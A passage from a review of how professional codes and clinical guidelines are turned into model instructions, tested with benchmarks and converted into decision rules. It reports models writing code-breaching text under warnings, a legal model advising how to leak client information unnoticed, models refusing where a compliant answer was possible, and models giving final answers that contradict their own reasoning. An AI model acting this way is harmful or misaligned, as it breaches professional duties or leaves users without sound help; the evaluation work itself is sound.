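The first row also shows how a rewrite can increase agreement by changing the duty. If a user asks for a soup recipe, the recipe plainly doesn't promote torture, but it is hard to say whether it "opposes torture". The original needed a condition such as "when the subject comes up". The revision removed that need by replacing a duty to speak out with a duty to refrain. A profession might care about the difference, because a duty to discourage unsafe practice requires more of an engineer than a duty not to encourage it.

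Seven people checked whether the revised rules kept their original meaning. A majority thought that each of the five rules revised by the trained model did, but only one of the five revised by the prompt-based method. In the worst case, the rule about long-term risks became a demand for an original song or rhyme that teaches positive behaviour. He et al. conclude that a human should review the revisions, and they acknowledge that interpreters can agree on a rule without understanding what its author meant.

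### One clause, five remedies

*The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)* (Gupta and Kastner, 2021), a tool for guideline writers, discusses a recommendation on how often people with type 2 diabetes should test their own blood sugar. The original recommendation calls for "infrequent" testing for those on medicines that are not associated with hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). A developer could deal with "infrequent" in five ways. The once- or twice-weekly figure below comes from Gupta and Kastner, and the other details are illustrations that a clinician would need to check.

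| Remedy | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Agreed threshold | Suggest testing once or twice a week, and mention that experts chose the figure by consensus. |
| Worked cases | A patient is stable on metformin and tests four times a day: suggest testing less. Another takes metformin but has just started steroid tablets: suggest asking the clinic about testing more for now. |
| List of factors | Consider recent changes in treatment, symptoms, other illnesses and whether the patient acts on the results. |
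| Question to the user | Ask which diabetes medicines the patient takes before suggesting a frequency. |
| Referral | Tell the patient to agree on a frequency with their clinic. |

The threshold is the easiest to test, because anyone can see that "test every day" departs from it. It suits quantities that experts are willing to fix, and it works better for laboratory values than for symptoms that patients describe. But Gupta and Kastner attach a note that there was too little evidence for a specific frequency, and they advise authors who are vague on purpose to say so and explain why. A developer who copies the number without the note makes the advice look firmer than it is.

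Their rewrite also changes who is covered. The original applies to people "receiving medications not associated with hypoglycemia", while the new version applies to anyone not receiving medications that are associated with it. The new version therefore also covers patients who manage the disease by diet alone. They probably intended this, but a second reader should look for changes of this kind.

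Worked cases convey a judgment that is hard to put into a number. *Validation, visibility, vagueness and variation* examined British guidelines on antibiotics and similar drugs for cattle and sheep. It found that undefined terms left vets to "fill in the blanks", and it recommends both definitions and real-life examples. Cases are weak guides to situations that fall between them. The two diabetes cases, for example, give a model no guidance on a patient with a bad cold.

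A list of factors covers more situations, but it probably reduces disagreement least, because two interpreters can weigh the same factors differently. The list does make an answer easier to review if the model has to state which factors it relied on.

Asking the user works when the user knows the missing fact. A patient can name their medicines but cannot know what a guideline panel meant by "infrequent", so the developer or the panel has to define it before anyone uses the system. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a system that can ask users about meaning because they wrote the instructions. Before it writes any code, it quotes the unclear phrase, explains why it matters and offers two readings. An early version could report up to three unclear phrases per run, and over 60 runs it reported 172 out of a possible 180.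 This suggests that a model will use nearly all the questions it is allowed, so a developer should limit questions to facts that would change the advice.

Referral keeps the judgment with a professional, as the people who write standards intend. It is the right choice when the decision needs an examination or when a mistake would be serious. But the assistant would be pointless if it referred people to a professional over every vague clause. A patient who only wants to know whether four tests a day are too many should get a better answer than a referral.

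No study seems to compare all five on the same clause. The nearest evidence is a finding by Chen and Zhang, described by Dong and colleagues, about people judging unclear items. Extra context helped when individuals were unsure, and discussion helped when they disagreed with one another, but applying one remedy to everything tended to improve one problem while worsening the other. This suggests asking a question when a fact is missing and holding a meeting when experts disagree.

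A combination makes the most sense for the diabetes clause. The model would ask which medicines the patient takes. If none is associated with hypoglycaemia, it would suggest testing once or twice a week and say that this figure is a consensus. If the patient reports symptoms or a recent change in treatment, it would refer them to the clinic. The developer should keep the original wording beside the new instruction, along with who approved the change and why. Courts can often consult such a record when interpreting a statute, but He and colleagues note that the constitutions written for AI models have lacked one.

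## Testing a model against named clauses

A developer who adds a code of ethics to a model's system prompt needs to test the model against the code's clauses before and after the change. If the model's answers then respect 70% of the clauses, the developer can't tell whether the code helped without the earlier score. The scoring rules should stay the same after the first test, because a developer who can adjust them later can make almost any specification look successful.

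The test also needs to show which clause a model has breached. General safety tests check for broad kinds of harm, and a deed that breaches the notaries' code doesn't resemble any of them. Anichkov and colleagues designed their test, TenetBench, so that every failure corresponds to one provision of one code. A developer can look up that provision and rewrite the instruction, and the body that issued the code can see which duty the assistant breached.

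### From a clause to a pair of requests

The test covers the 395 clauses that passed the researchers' filter. A language model wrote four scenarios for nearly every clause. Each scenario describes a work situation where the clause applies, including the setting, the people, the event that prompts the request, some constraints and how someone could breach the clause.

The model then wrote two requests together from each scenario: one that invites a breach of the clause, and its benign twin, a legitimate request with the same situation, people and constraints. In an invented example, a code requires financial advisers to itemise their charges in statements to clients. The first request might ask for a statement that shows a single total, and the twin for one that lists each charge.

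The final set has 3,433 pairs, because some scenarios produced five pairs in different styles. A tested model receives only the text of the request, not the clause or the planned breach, and automatic checks search the request for words that would reveal either. Specialists later reviewed a sample and rated 99.5% of its breach-inviting items fully plausible for the profession.

The test includes the twins because a model that refused every request would never breach a clause but would be useless. A model that declines the single-total statement and writes the itemised one has told the two apart, while a model that declines both is merely cautious about client statements.

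The twins were meant to be benign, but some were not. Nobody had checked them against their clauses, and answers to the twins conflicted with the clause 17.1% of the time. A few bad twins caused most of these conflicts. Of the 279 used to compare models, 209 never led to a conflict, while 16 led to one with every model. Anyone building a similar test should check the twins first and drop any that invite a breach.

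The breach-inviting request was longer than its twin in about 70% of pairs, so a model might have been reacting to length. The researchers checked this by comparing only pairs whose requests differed in length by no more than five words. In the median model, the gap between refusal rates for breach-inviting requests and their twins shrank only from 11.1 to 9.9 percentage points.

### Three judgements on each answer

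A model judge, which is a language model that scores other models' answers, reads the clause, the scenario, the request and the answer. It decides three things separately:

1. whether the answer carries out the requested action;
2. whether its content conflicts with the clause;
3. whether it refuses, warns or does neither.

A fixed function, not the judge, determines the final verdict from the three decisions, as shown here with the results for Claude Sonnet 5, the top-scoring model.

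| Outcome | Content conflicts with the clause? | Claude Sonnet 5, answers out of 279 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and does not do the task | No | 185 |
| Does the task within the clause | No | 52 |
| Warns but writes the conflicting text | Yes | 24 |
| Writes the conflicting text without comment | Yes | 18 |
| Refuses in words but writes the conflicting text | Yes | 0 |

The main score is the non-conflict rate, the share of breach-inviting requests for which the model's response does not conflict with the clause. Claude Sonnet 5 produced 24 + 18 = 42 conflicts, so its rate is 1 − 42/279 = 0.849. It refused only 7 of the 279 twins (2.5%), so its score does not come from refusing everything.

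Under the scoring rules, a warning does not excuse a conflict. Anichkov and colleagues adapted this rule from HarmBench, an earlier safety test. Other researchers have instead counted general advice with suitable disclaimers as safe. That view has some merit, because a professional who reads a warning can still decide not to use the text. But when a notary pastes a provision from the chat into a deed, the warning does not go with it.

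Counting warned conflicts as acceptable would raise some models' scores considerably. Claude Sonnet 5 would rise from 84.9% to 93.5%, and one version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which warns often, would rise from 28.7% to 57.0%. The judge records warnings separately, so readers who prefer this more lenient rule can recalculate the scores.

### Checking the judge

A model judge's verdicts may differ from those of qualified people, or the judge may react to whatever looks improper and ignore the clause. The researchers checked for both problems. They fixed the judge's instructions before anyone had labelled an answer, so they could not adjust the judge to match the labels.

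For the first check, three specialists labelled 1,860 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and an adjudicator decided the cases they left open. Agreement was measured by Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the 1,200 answers to requests that invited a breach, the judge's agreement with the final labels was 0.894 for the action, 0.915 for the conflict and 0.926 for the refusal or warning. The specialists agreed less with one another. Pairs of them scored 0.731 to 0.840 on whether an answer conflicted with the clause, which suggests that some answers are hard even for specialists to judge.

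The second check is clause substitution. The researchers took 300 answers that the judge had found in conflict with a clause, then had it judge the same answers against a clause from another profession's code. A judge that reads the clause should now find no conflict, because a rule for auditors, for example, has no bearing on a nurse's letter. The judge reversed 91.3% of its verdicts.

The model reversed only 68.7% of its verdicts when the new clause came from the same code. Part of that difference is correct, since neighbouring clauses overlap. Someone who had not seen the verdicts read 30 of these same-code substitutions and found that the new clause did apply to the case in nine of them.

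Substitution requires no specialists, so any developer who uses a model judge can do it. It shows that a verdict depends on the clause, but not that the verdict is right.

The judge failed one of the researchers' checks. It reads the scenario along with two notes left over from writing the test, which describe the ethical tension and how the clause could be breached. Without the notes, a net 6% of 700 verdicts moved towards "no conflict", three times the limit the researchers set in advance. Where removing the notes changed the verdict, the specialists' labels mostly matched the verdict made with the notes. But the specialists had seen the notes too, so this doesn't settle which verdict is right. The conflict rates may be a few percentage points too high.

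### What models do without the code

The tested models were not given a code or reminded of one, so their scores are a baseline. The panel had fourteen entries, each a model in a particular reasoning mode. Most were open models, many of them small, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the only frontier model. Of the 3,906 answers to requests that invited a breach, 2,622 (67.1%) conflicted with the clause, and 2,215 of those contained neither a refusal nor a warning. The average depends heavily on which models were on the panel, so it is not an estimate for the best current assistants.

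| Model | Non-conflict rate | Refused | Did the task within the clause | Twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9% | 66.3% | 18.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.7% | 49.1% | 22.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.9% | 41.2% | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.5% | 25.8% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.2% | 12.2% | 14.0% | 0.7% |
| YandexGPT 5.1 | 24.0% | 7.5% | 16.5% | 0.4% |
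| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 2.2% | 13.3% | 0% |

Model generation mattered more than size. Qwen3.6-27B scored 56 points higher than Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation, and more than four times as high. Some of that gap could be bias, because the judge and the model that wrote the requests share a base model with Qwen3.6-27B. But when the researchers had a model from another family rewrite the requests, the results ruled out an advantage of more than 6.8 points for the original request writer's family.

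Warnings were a poor sign of good conduct. Of 551 answers that included a warning but no refusal, 400 (72.6%) still contained the conflicting text. A developer who counts warnings in an assistant's logs as successes would overrate the models that warn most.

Results also varied by type of duty. The models did best on confidentiality, with a non-conflict rate of 61.1% against 27.9% for all other duties combined. On these requests they were far more likely to write the text while leaving out what they shouldn't disclose, but no more likely to refuse. Anichkov and colleagues suggest that general safety training already covers privacy. The models did worst on duties specific to professional life, such as following a set procedure (23.2%) or dealing properly with conflicts of interest (25.2%).

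The eleven weaker entries complied with prohibitions twice as often as obligations (28.7% against 14.3%), while the top three complied with both at almost the same rate. Breaching an obligation usually means leaving something out, and a request to shorten a client statement looks like ordinary editing even when it would remove required content. Converting a code for a weaker model therefore calls for more effort on the obligations, such as listing what each kind of document must contain.

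Two of the three models tested followed the code clearly less well when they reasoned before answering. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 63.8% without reasoning to 42.0% with it, and Qwen3.6-27B fell from 71.4% to 52.9%. The third model's score also fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

The two models still noticed the problem but were less likely to refuse. With reasoning, they answered 44 requests that they refused without it. In 21 of these cases they wrote the conflicting text under a warning, in 4 they wrote it without comment, and in 19 they did the task without violating the clause. Those 19 answers are arguably better than the refusals they replaced, although the non-conflict rate counts both the same.

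### How much of the score is caution

Models rank higher in the table above almost entirely because they refuse more. From top to bottom, the share of refusals drops from 66.3% to 2.2%, while the share of tasks done within the clause stays between about 10% and 23%. The researchers concede this, calling what they measure "closer to domain-scoped caution than to conformance with a professional code", and withdraw the broader claim that the ranking shows how well models conform.

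The caution is at least selective, since no model refused more than 2.9% of the twins. The models also largely agreed on which requests to refuse. Of the 274 refusals by the eleven weaker entries, 251 were of requests that Claude Sonnet 5 also refused. The models seem to treat the same breaches as obvious but to differ in how obvious a breach must be before they refuse.

For someone who uses the assistant at work, though, a refusal is often the second-best answer. An adviser who asks for a single-total statement may not know the rule, and the best response would be an itemised statement with a sentence explaining why. A developer should report the two kinds of success separately. If adding a code to the prompt raises only the refusals, the model has become more careful but no better at doing the job properly. The second category also needs a spot check, because 46 of its 573 answers had not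 refused, breached or done anything.

### Testing clinical recommendations

Clinical guidelines need a different kind of test. A doctor or patient usually asks an ordinary question, with nothing improper to refuse, and the model goes wrong by leaving out something the guideline recommends.

CPGBench is one such test, which Tan and colleagues used to compare how well models recognise recommendations with how well they follow them. It draws on 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and 2025 by bodies in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations from the guidelines. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the conversations and marked the reply in which a clinician applies the recommendation.

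For the recognition task, the researchers removed only the marker. For the adherence task, they cut the conversation just before the marked reply and gave the tested model no further instructions. GPT-4o then judged whether the model's own reply contained the recommendation.

| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Gave the correct title | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
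| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

How many recommendations a model recognises is a poor guide to how many it follows. Llama3-8B recognised as many as GPT-5 but followed only about a third as many. Tan and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, but that is only partly right, because the recognition task includes the advice in the conversation. A model can succeed by spotting the advice there, without having remembered the guideline. Some failures to follow a recommendation may therefore be failures of memory, which supplying the text could fix.

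The gap between recognising recommendations and following them was wider for the 6,632 recommendations where an omission or delay could cause severe harm within hours or days. All eight models recognised these more often than the full set but followed them slightly less often. GPT-5, for instance, recognised 86.9% and followed 61.3%.

Fifty-six clinicians found nearly all of the 1,500 conversations they reviewed at least partly suitable for both tasks, although more than half contained a minor flaw, such as a missing alternative treatment. Clinicians and medical students also scored 600 of the tested models' replies. Where they gave a clear yes or no on adherence, GPT-4o's judgments mostly matched theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70.

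However, they rated about 44% of the replies as only a partial match. GPT-4o had to score these as either followed or not followed, and it chose "not followed" slightly more often. It was too lenient in one case, accepting a reply that mentioned only "immunotherapy" when the guideline recommended a particular drug, tebentafusp, for an eye cancer. Because so many replies were partial matches, the adherence rates are more useful for comparing models than for measuring any one model exactly.

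The test also has no equivalent of the benign twin. A model that gave every piece of advice it could think of would do well, even if much of it did not apply. Developers can add a twin by changing one fact in a case so that the recommendation no longer applies. The benzodiazepine guideline excludes people who have used the drug for less than two weeks, so the twin of the woman who has taken lorazepam daily for ten years could be a woman of the same age who has taken it for ten days. The model should raise tapering only with the first woman.

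### Newer clinical results

Better models than those eight now exist. Tests of newer models still find large gaps, though they measure somewhat different things.

In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen models the relevant guideline along with each case. The scores therefore measure how well models perform with access to the guideline and provide no baseline without it. When the models received all the facts at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision in 75.4% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.1% and GPT-5.4 in 63.1%.

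The scores fell sharply when the models had to collect the facts by asking the patient one question at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped to 45.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 28.7% and GPT-5.4 to 23.7%. Format problems explain some of this, as GPT-5.4 completed only about three-quarters of the conversations in the required form. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of them in that form and still lost 30 points. A developer whose assistant will talk to patients should therefore test it in conversation, because written cases that contain every fact will overstate how well it performs.

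In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models released up to April 2026 on 1,586 decisions from American cancer guidelines. For 35.7% of the decisions, none of the models gave the correct answer. The failures were concentrated in cases where a model first had to choose which pathway of the guideline applied. In 3% to 9% of all items, a model stated the correct next step in its reasoning and then gave a different final answer.

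Two of the nine models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, committed to an unsafe action three to five times as often as the rest, without scoring higher overall. In many of the items, the correct response is to ask for a missing test result before recommending anything. A test of guideline adherence should include some cases like these, or it will reward models for guessing.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) tests the most recent models on 333 tasks. To pass a task, a model must make the correct diagnosis, take all the required clinical actions and ask every question on a list of essential ones. Claude Opus 5 passed 29.4% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 28.8% and GPT-6 Astra 24.3%. The much older GPT-4o mini passed 0.6%, so models have clearly improved over the years. The scores are low partly because a single missed question fails the whole task, so they can't be compared with rates of adherence to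 single recommendations.

### Tests for lawyers, financial analysts and psychologists

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse requests that would violate professional codes. The researchers wrote 887 requests that would breach the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, 911 that would breach a code for financial analysts and 837 that would breach the American Medical Association's principles. They kept a request only if three experts in the field all agreed on it. Two model judges scored each answer from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance.

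GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best among the general-purpose models. Models specialised in law did badly and often treated an improper request as a client's question to answer. When asked how to leak a client's information to the press without getting caught, the legal model DISC-LawLLM suggested encrypted messaging apps. Several open models hedged and then complied. Anichkov and colleagues found the same pattern in answers with warnings.

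Every request in that test is improper, so refusal always earns the best score. Hui and colleagues ran a separate set of safe requests to catch models that refuse too much and saw no clear increase in wrongful refusals. But the safe requests were not paired with the improper ones, so the results don't show whether a model can tell a breach from legitimate work on the same matter. Some of the improper requests are also blatant. A lawyer who uses an assistant in good faith is more likely to ask for something like the single-total statement than for help with a leak.

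*PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) draws 392 principles from five Australian codes and policy documents for psychologists and psychiatrists. It tests a model's knowledge of the principles with 1,377 multiple-choice questions and its behaviour with 2,612 open questions. An answer to an open question counts as ethical only if it is of adequate quality and breaks none of eight kinds of rule, such as those on confidentiality or claiming false credentials.

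The fourteen models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the scores say little about leading assistants. The comparisons between related models are more useful:

| Model | Knowledge questions correct | Open answers that refused | Open answers judged ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, the base model | 75.3% | 17.8% | 84.8% |
| Meditron3-14B, trained further on medical text | 81.0% | 15.5% | 69.1% |
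| Crispers-14B, trained further for mental health | 71.8% | 21.5% | 64.9% |

Meditron3-14B showed better knowledge of the principles than its base model but behaved worse. Crispers-14B refused more often than the base model and also behaved worse. An exam on the code or a count of refusals would not have revealed the worse behavior. However, a model judge scored the open answers, and the paper gives no figures for the judge's agreement with human raters.

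Many of the models also gave American information, such as a US suicide hotline, although the prompt specified an Australian context. A test of a national code should check for this, since a kind, sensible answer can still send someone to a service in the wrong country.

### Using the test before and after a change

Once the baseline exists, the developer converts the code and gives the model the same requests again. Comparing the two answers to each request gives a more precise result than comparing two overall percentages. Even so, small tests can't detect small improvements. With 279 requests per model, and after allowing for the many comparisons they made, Anichkov and colleagues could reliably separate two models only when their rates differed by about 7.5 percentage points or more. A developer who makes a single comparison can detect a somewhat smaller difference. But the journalists'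 code has only five usable clauses, so four requests per clause makes a test of 20 requests, in which each answer changes the rate by five points.

The developer should also set some requests aside and not look at them while writing the prompt or the training data. Otherwise the model may do better on the test without following the code more closely. The researchers similarly withheld 220 pairs from publication so that they could later tell whether a model had trained on the rest.

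It also helps to run the test on answers known to be bad. Before using their judge, the researchers gave it eleven invented cases with obvious breaches, and it caught all eleven. But when they extended the test to two codes in English, twelve parts of the software silently continued to treat the text as Russian. One of them searched English requests for a list of forbidden Russian words, found none and reported that everything had passed.

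## Writing recommendations as decision rules

When tests show that a model departs from a guideline, a developer can move part of the decision to ordinary software. Each recommendation becomes a rule, and the software works out which rules apply to a patient. A language model can write the rules, read the patient's notes or apply the rules to the notes, but it does some of these tasks much better than others.

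### From a sentence to a rule

Gupta and colleagues automated the writing of rules for NICE's guidance on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer. They gave the text to Claude Opus 4.5 and split the conversion into three steps, each with its own prompt:

1. **Extract the terms.** The model lists the medical terms in the text under fixed headings such as symptoms, imaging and treatments.
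2. **Define the relations.** The model decides what the program must be able to state about those terms, for example that a patient has a symptom or that a doctor should offer a scan.
3. **Write the rules.** The model combines the terms and relations into if-then rules.

Each step produces a file that a clinician can read and correct before the next step uses it. All three prompts contain the same six worked examples, which come from recommendations on pancreatic cancer.

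The rules are in answer set programming (ASP), where the programmer writes down facts and rules and a program called a solver works out what follows from them. An ASP rule starts with its conclusion, followed by the symbol ":-", which means "if", and then the conditions. NICE's recommendation on urgent CT scans covers patients who are 60 or older, have lost weight and have at least one of seven other problems. The model turned it into this rule (the seven problems are in alphabetical order here, which makes no difference to the result):

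```
consider("CT", "urgent") :-
    age(X), X >= 60,
    have("weight loss"),
    1 { have("abdominal pain"); have("back pain");
        have("constipation"); have("diarrhoea");
        have("nausea"); have("new-onset diabetes");
        have("vomiting") } 7.
```

The numbers around the curly brackets mean that at least one and at most seven of the listed items must be true.

If a guideline recommends one test "and/or" another, the curly brackets go in the conclusion, and the solver accepts either test or both. A prohibition becomes a rule with no conclusion, which rules out any answer where all its conditions hold. One example is NICE's advice not to use endoscopic ultrasound to detect pancreatic cancer in people with hereditary pancreatitis. If another rule firmly requires the forbidden test, the solver reports that no answer exists instead of dropping the test. This helps a developer find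 conflicts between clauses but is much less useful to a doctor waiting for advice.

### Two patients

To apply the rules, Gupta and colleagues give the model the finished rules and a patient's notes, and ask it to write down only the facts the rules use. The solver then combines these facts with the rules.

Suppose the first patient is a 67-year-old man with weight loss and back pain. The model writes three facts: age(67), have("weight loss") and have("back pain"). He is over 60 and has lost weight, and back pain is one of the seven listed problems, so the solver returns consider("CT", "urgent"). His doctor can trace that result to one rule and three facts and check each fact against the notes.

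The second patient is a 58-year-old woman with weight loss, back pain and new-onset diabetes. She has two of the listed problems but is too young for the rule, so it returns nothing. Her doctor shouldn't read this as an all-clear. NICE's *Recommendations organised by site of cancer* suggests considering a review for people who have a symptom linked to cancer but do not meet the criteria, and contacting a specialist if there is still doubt about a referral. That advice comes before the recommendations, so a developer who converts only the recommendations will leave it out. The software should at least display that no rule applied and repeat the advice about a review.

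Both examples work only if the notes contain the words "weight loss". If the notes mention only that the patient's clothes have become loose, the model has to decide whether that counts, and the CT recommendation doesn't specify how much weight a person must lose. Primary Care Notebook's *NICE urgent cancer guidance* includes a separate recommendation on unexplained weight loss in the same age group, with a threshold of more than 5% within six months. Unless the developer adopts a figure like this, the rule looks exact but depends on how the model interprets a vague term.

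### What happens to "consider"

The solver returned the word "consider" for the first patient. NICE uses that word for a weaker recommendation than "offer", but the program doesn't define it and treats it only as a label. Replacing it with a nonsense word would not change which patients the solver selects.

The two verbs differ in practice because the prompt for writing rules includes a background rule for "offer" but not for "consider". Once the program recommends offering something, that rule treats it as already offered. Later recommendations can then build on earlier ones, such as one for a second test when the first was unclear. If the doctor considers the CT scan and orders it, someone has to enter that as a new fact before any follow-up rule can use it.

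The developer therefore has to decide what the assistant should do when a rule returns "consider". It could show the scan as an option, list the facts that triggered the rule and leave the decision to the doctor and patient. This would fit NICE's *Pancreatic cancer in adults* (2018), under which professionals must take the recommendations into account but need not apply them. Software that ordered a scan whenever the rule applied would be stricter than the committee's recommendation, even though the rule translates it faithfully.

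### How well the model wrote the rules

Three clinicians used a near-plain English version of each rule to compare it with the original recommendation. They rated each rule as correct, incorrect, missing key information or containing invented content, and noted recommendations that had produced no rule. Their agreement was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.72 and 0.86.

For pancreatic cancer, the clinicians rated most of the translations correct, and the three-step method did better than a one-step version given the same examples. For lung cancer, 54.8% of the three-step translations were correct, against 58.2% of the one-step translations. With only three raters, that difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.25). A third version, given no worked examples, didn't produce valid ASP. The examples are clearly necessary, but the evidence for splitting the work into steps is mixed.

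The three-step method also left fewer lung cancer recommendations untranslated. Gupta and colleagues consider this an advantage because a partly wrong rule is easier to fix than a missing one. That is true if an expert reviews every rule. Without a review, a wrong rule will produce advice, so a missing rule might be safer.

The lung cancer result is probably the better guide to how the method would do on a new guideline, because the model had already seen translations of several pancreatic cancer recommendations among its six worked examples. The worked example for the urgent CT scan applies to people over 60, which wrongly excludes those who are exactly 60, and it requires the weight loss to be "unexplained", a word that isn't in NICE's recommendation. The model's own rule has neither mistake, so the model didn't simply copy the example. Rules written by people need testing too, and for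 the CT scan example a developer should try patients aged 59, 60 and 61.

Most errors were missing details in otherwise plausible rules. For example, the model wrote "surveillance" without naming the disease, or left out "urgent". The clinicians classed such translations as incomplete "but still clinically effective". That seems generous when "urgent" is missing, because the patient might then wait for a routine appointment.

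The model also made errors in the order of events. NICE recommends a CT scan before draining the bile duct in people with obstructive jaundice, but the model never represented the drainage as a separate action. A program built from that rule would recommend the scan without warning a doctor who planned to drain the duct first.

The model rarely invented content. It did so once in the pancreatic cancer rules, writing "pancreatic protocol CT", a specialised scan, where the guideline specified only a CT. Some recommendations produced no rule, such as one that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain type of scan. Leaving that one out was correct because it concerns how health services are organised and gives no action for an individual patient, and sorting the clauses first would have removed it.

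### What the score of 82.5% contains

Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 vignettes written by oncologists and compared the results with answers that clinicians had validated. The program scored 82.5% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's recommendations that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct recommendations that it gave:

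F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across the 20 patients, the program gave 59 of the 77 recommendations that were due, plus 7 that were not. Its precision was 59/66, or 89.4%, and its recall was 59/77, or 76.6%. F1, which combines them, is closer to the lower of the two, so a program can't score well by recommending everything or almost nothing.

The results for each patient make the score less impressive. Twenty of the 59 correct recommendations are the same prohibition on endoscopic ultrasound in hereditary pancreatitis, which counts as correct for every patient. None of the three vignettes printed in the paper mentions that disease, so these recommendations were probably easy to get right. Without them, F1 falls to about 76%.

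The program missed one recommendation in all seven patients for whom it was due: if the diagnosis is still unclear after a CT scan, doctors should offer a further scan, an endoscopic ultrasound with a tissue sample, or both. These seven cases are more than a third of the 18 omissions, and they matter because the patient gets a diagnosis through the further tests. Gupta and colleagues attribute most errors at this stage to missing or surplus patient facts, not to the rules. Even a change in word order can make a fact go missing. One worked example lists the term "unclear diagnosis" but uses "diagnosis unclear" in the rule, and a solver treats those as two unrelated facts. The paper doesn't show whether such a mismatch caused the seven omissions, but simple software could check that every term in a rule also appears in the list.

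A different problem probably explains most of the surplus recommendations. ASP treats any fact missing from the program as false. NICE recommends an urgent ultrasound scan only if CT is not available, and the worked example turns this into the condition `not available("CT scan")`. Doctors don't usually write in a patient's notes that the hospital has a CT scanner, so the solver treats CT as unavailable and recommends the ultrasound too. For all four patients who were due the CT recommendation, the program added what appears to be the ultrasound rule, which accounts for four of its seven surplus recommendations.

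Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and write that clinicians would have to oversee any practical use, partly to distinguish absent findings from unknown ones. Software could help by marking each fact as "yes", "no" or "not recorded", so that the assistant can ask about any unrecorded fact a rule depends on. The vignettes triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest still need test cases.

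### Letting the model answer the questions

In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave the model a larger part in applying the guideline. They had a model convert guidelines on headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer into trees of yes-or-no questions. The back pain tree came from a flowchart and the other two from text. Some questions lead directly to an action, such as referring the patient to the emergency department if they have a thunderclap headache, which is severe and peaks within seconds. Other steps require a count, such as at least two of three features for migraine.

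The researchers checked each tree by hand. The model had sometimes miscounted the required criteria, and it extracted time limits less reliably than symptoms. They fixed these mistakes by changing the prompt and generating the tree again, with some small manual corrections.

To assess a patient, a program starts at the top of the tree and sends GPT-4o each question along with the patient's notes. The program does any counting and chooses the next branch, so the model only has to answer yes or no. Every question, answer and branch goes into a log.

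| | Headache | Lower back pain | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | 128 | 99 | 96 |
| Vignettes labelled as referrals | 98 | 99 | 91 |
| Precision on referral | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall on referral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Number of possible actions | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| F1 for the exact pathway | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.47 for the headache pathways, but the results table and the text both give 0.44, so the lower figure is safer to quote. These pathway scores average the F1 scores of the individual actions, so rare actions count as much as common ones.

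A recall of 1.00 means that the system missed no patient who needed a referral. But a program that referred everyone would also have scored 1.00, and the test contained few patients who should not be referred. The back pain set had none, because every vignette led to some action and the researchers labelled them all as referrals. The headache set is more informative because 30 of its patients needed no referral. A precision of 0.82 implies that the system referred 21 or 22 of them. Its F1 for referral was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for referring everyone.

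### Negation, time and subjective symptoms

The errors depended heavily on the kind of fact the tree asked about. Deng and colleagues sorted their vignettes by the pattern of findings and calculated F1 for the exact pathway in each group:

| Findings in the vignette | Headache | Lower back pain | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant finding | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Several relevant findings | 0.41 | 0.73 | none tested |
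| One finding present and another ruled out | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Nothing that meets the criteria | 0.06 | none tested | 1.00 |

Negation caused the most trouble in the headache guideline. Doctors' notes often list symptoms that the patient doesn't have, as in "denies neurological deficits". The notes then mention the symptom a branch of the tree tests for, but only to rule it out, and the model often recommended a referral anyway. In one vignette, a 55-year-old woman at a routine check-up has no complaints and denies any new headaches. The correct result for her is no action, and patients like her make up the group with an F1 of 0.06.

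The prostate cancer guideline relies mostly on laboratory values. If a branch of the tree depends on whether a patient's prostate-specific antigen is at least 20 micrograms per litre and the notes give 22, a model is unlikely to misread them. That probably explains the perfect score for patients who met no criteria, though there were only five of them.

The difficulty with the back pain tree was timing. The tree separates a first episode that began within the past 12 weeks from pain that began within 12 weeks and has not improved after one to six weeks. A man whose first episode has lasted ten weeks could fit both descriptions unless his notes state whether the pain is improving. The question is therefore part of the problem, and a person applying the tree might also hesitate. Asking separately for the start date and any improvement would let ordinary software choose the branch.

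Longer vignettes were not consistently harder. For back pain, F1 was 0.84 for vignettes of up to 100 words, 0.76 for those of 100 to 200 words and 0.82 for longer ones.

### Early stopping and the limits of a log

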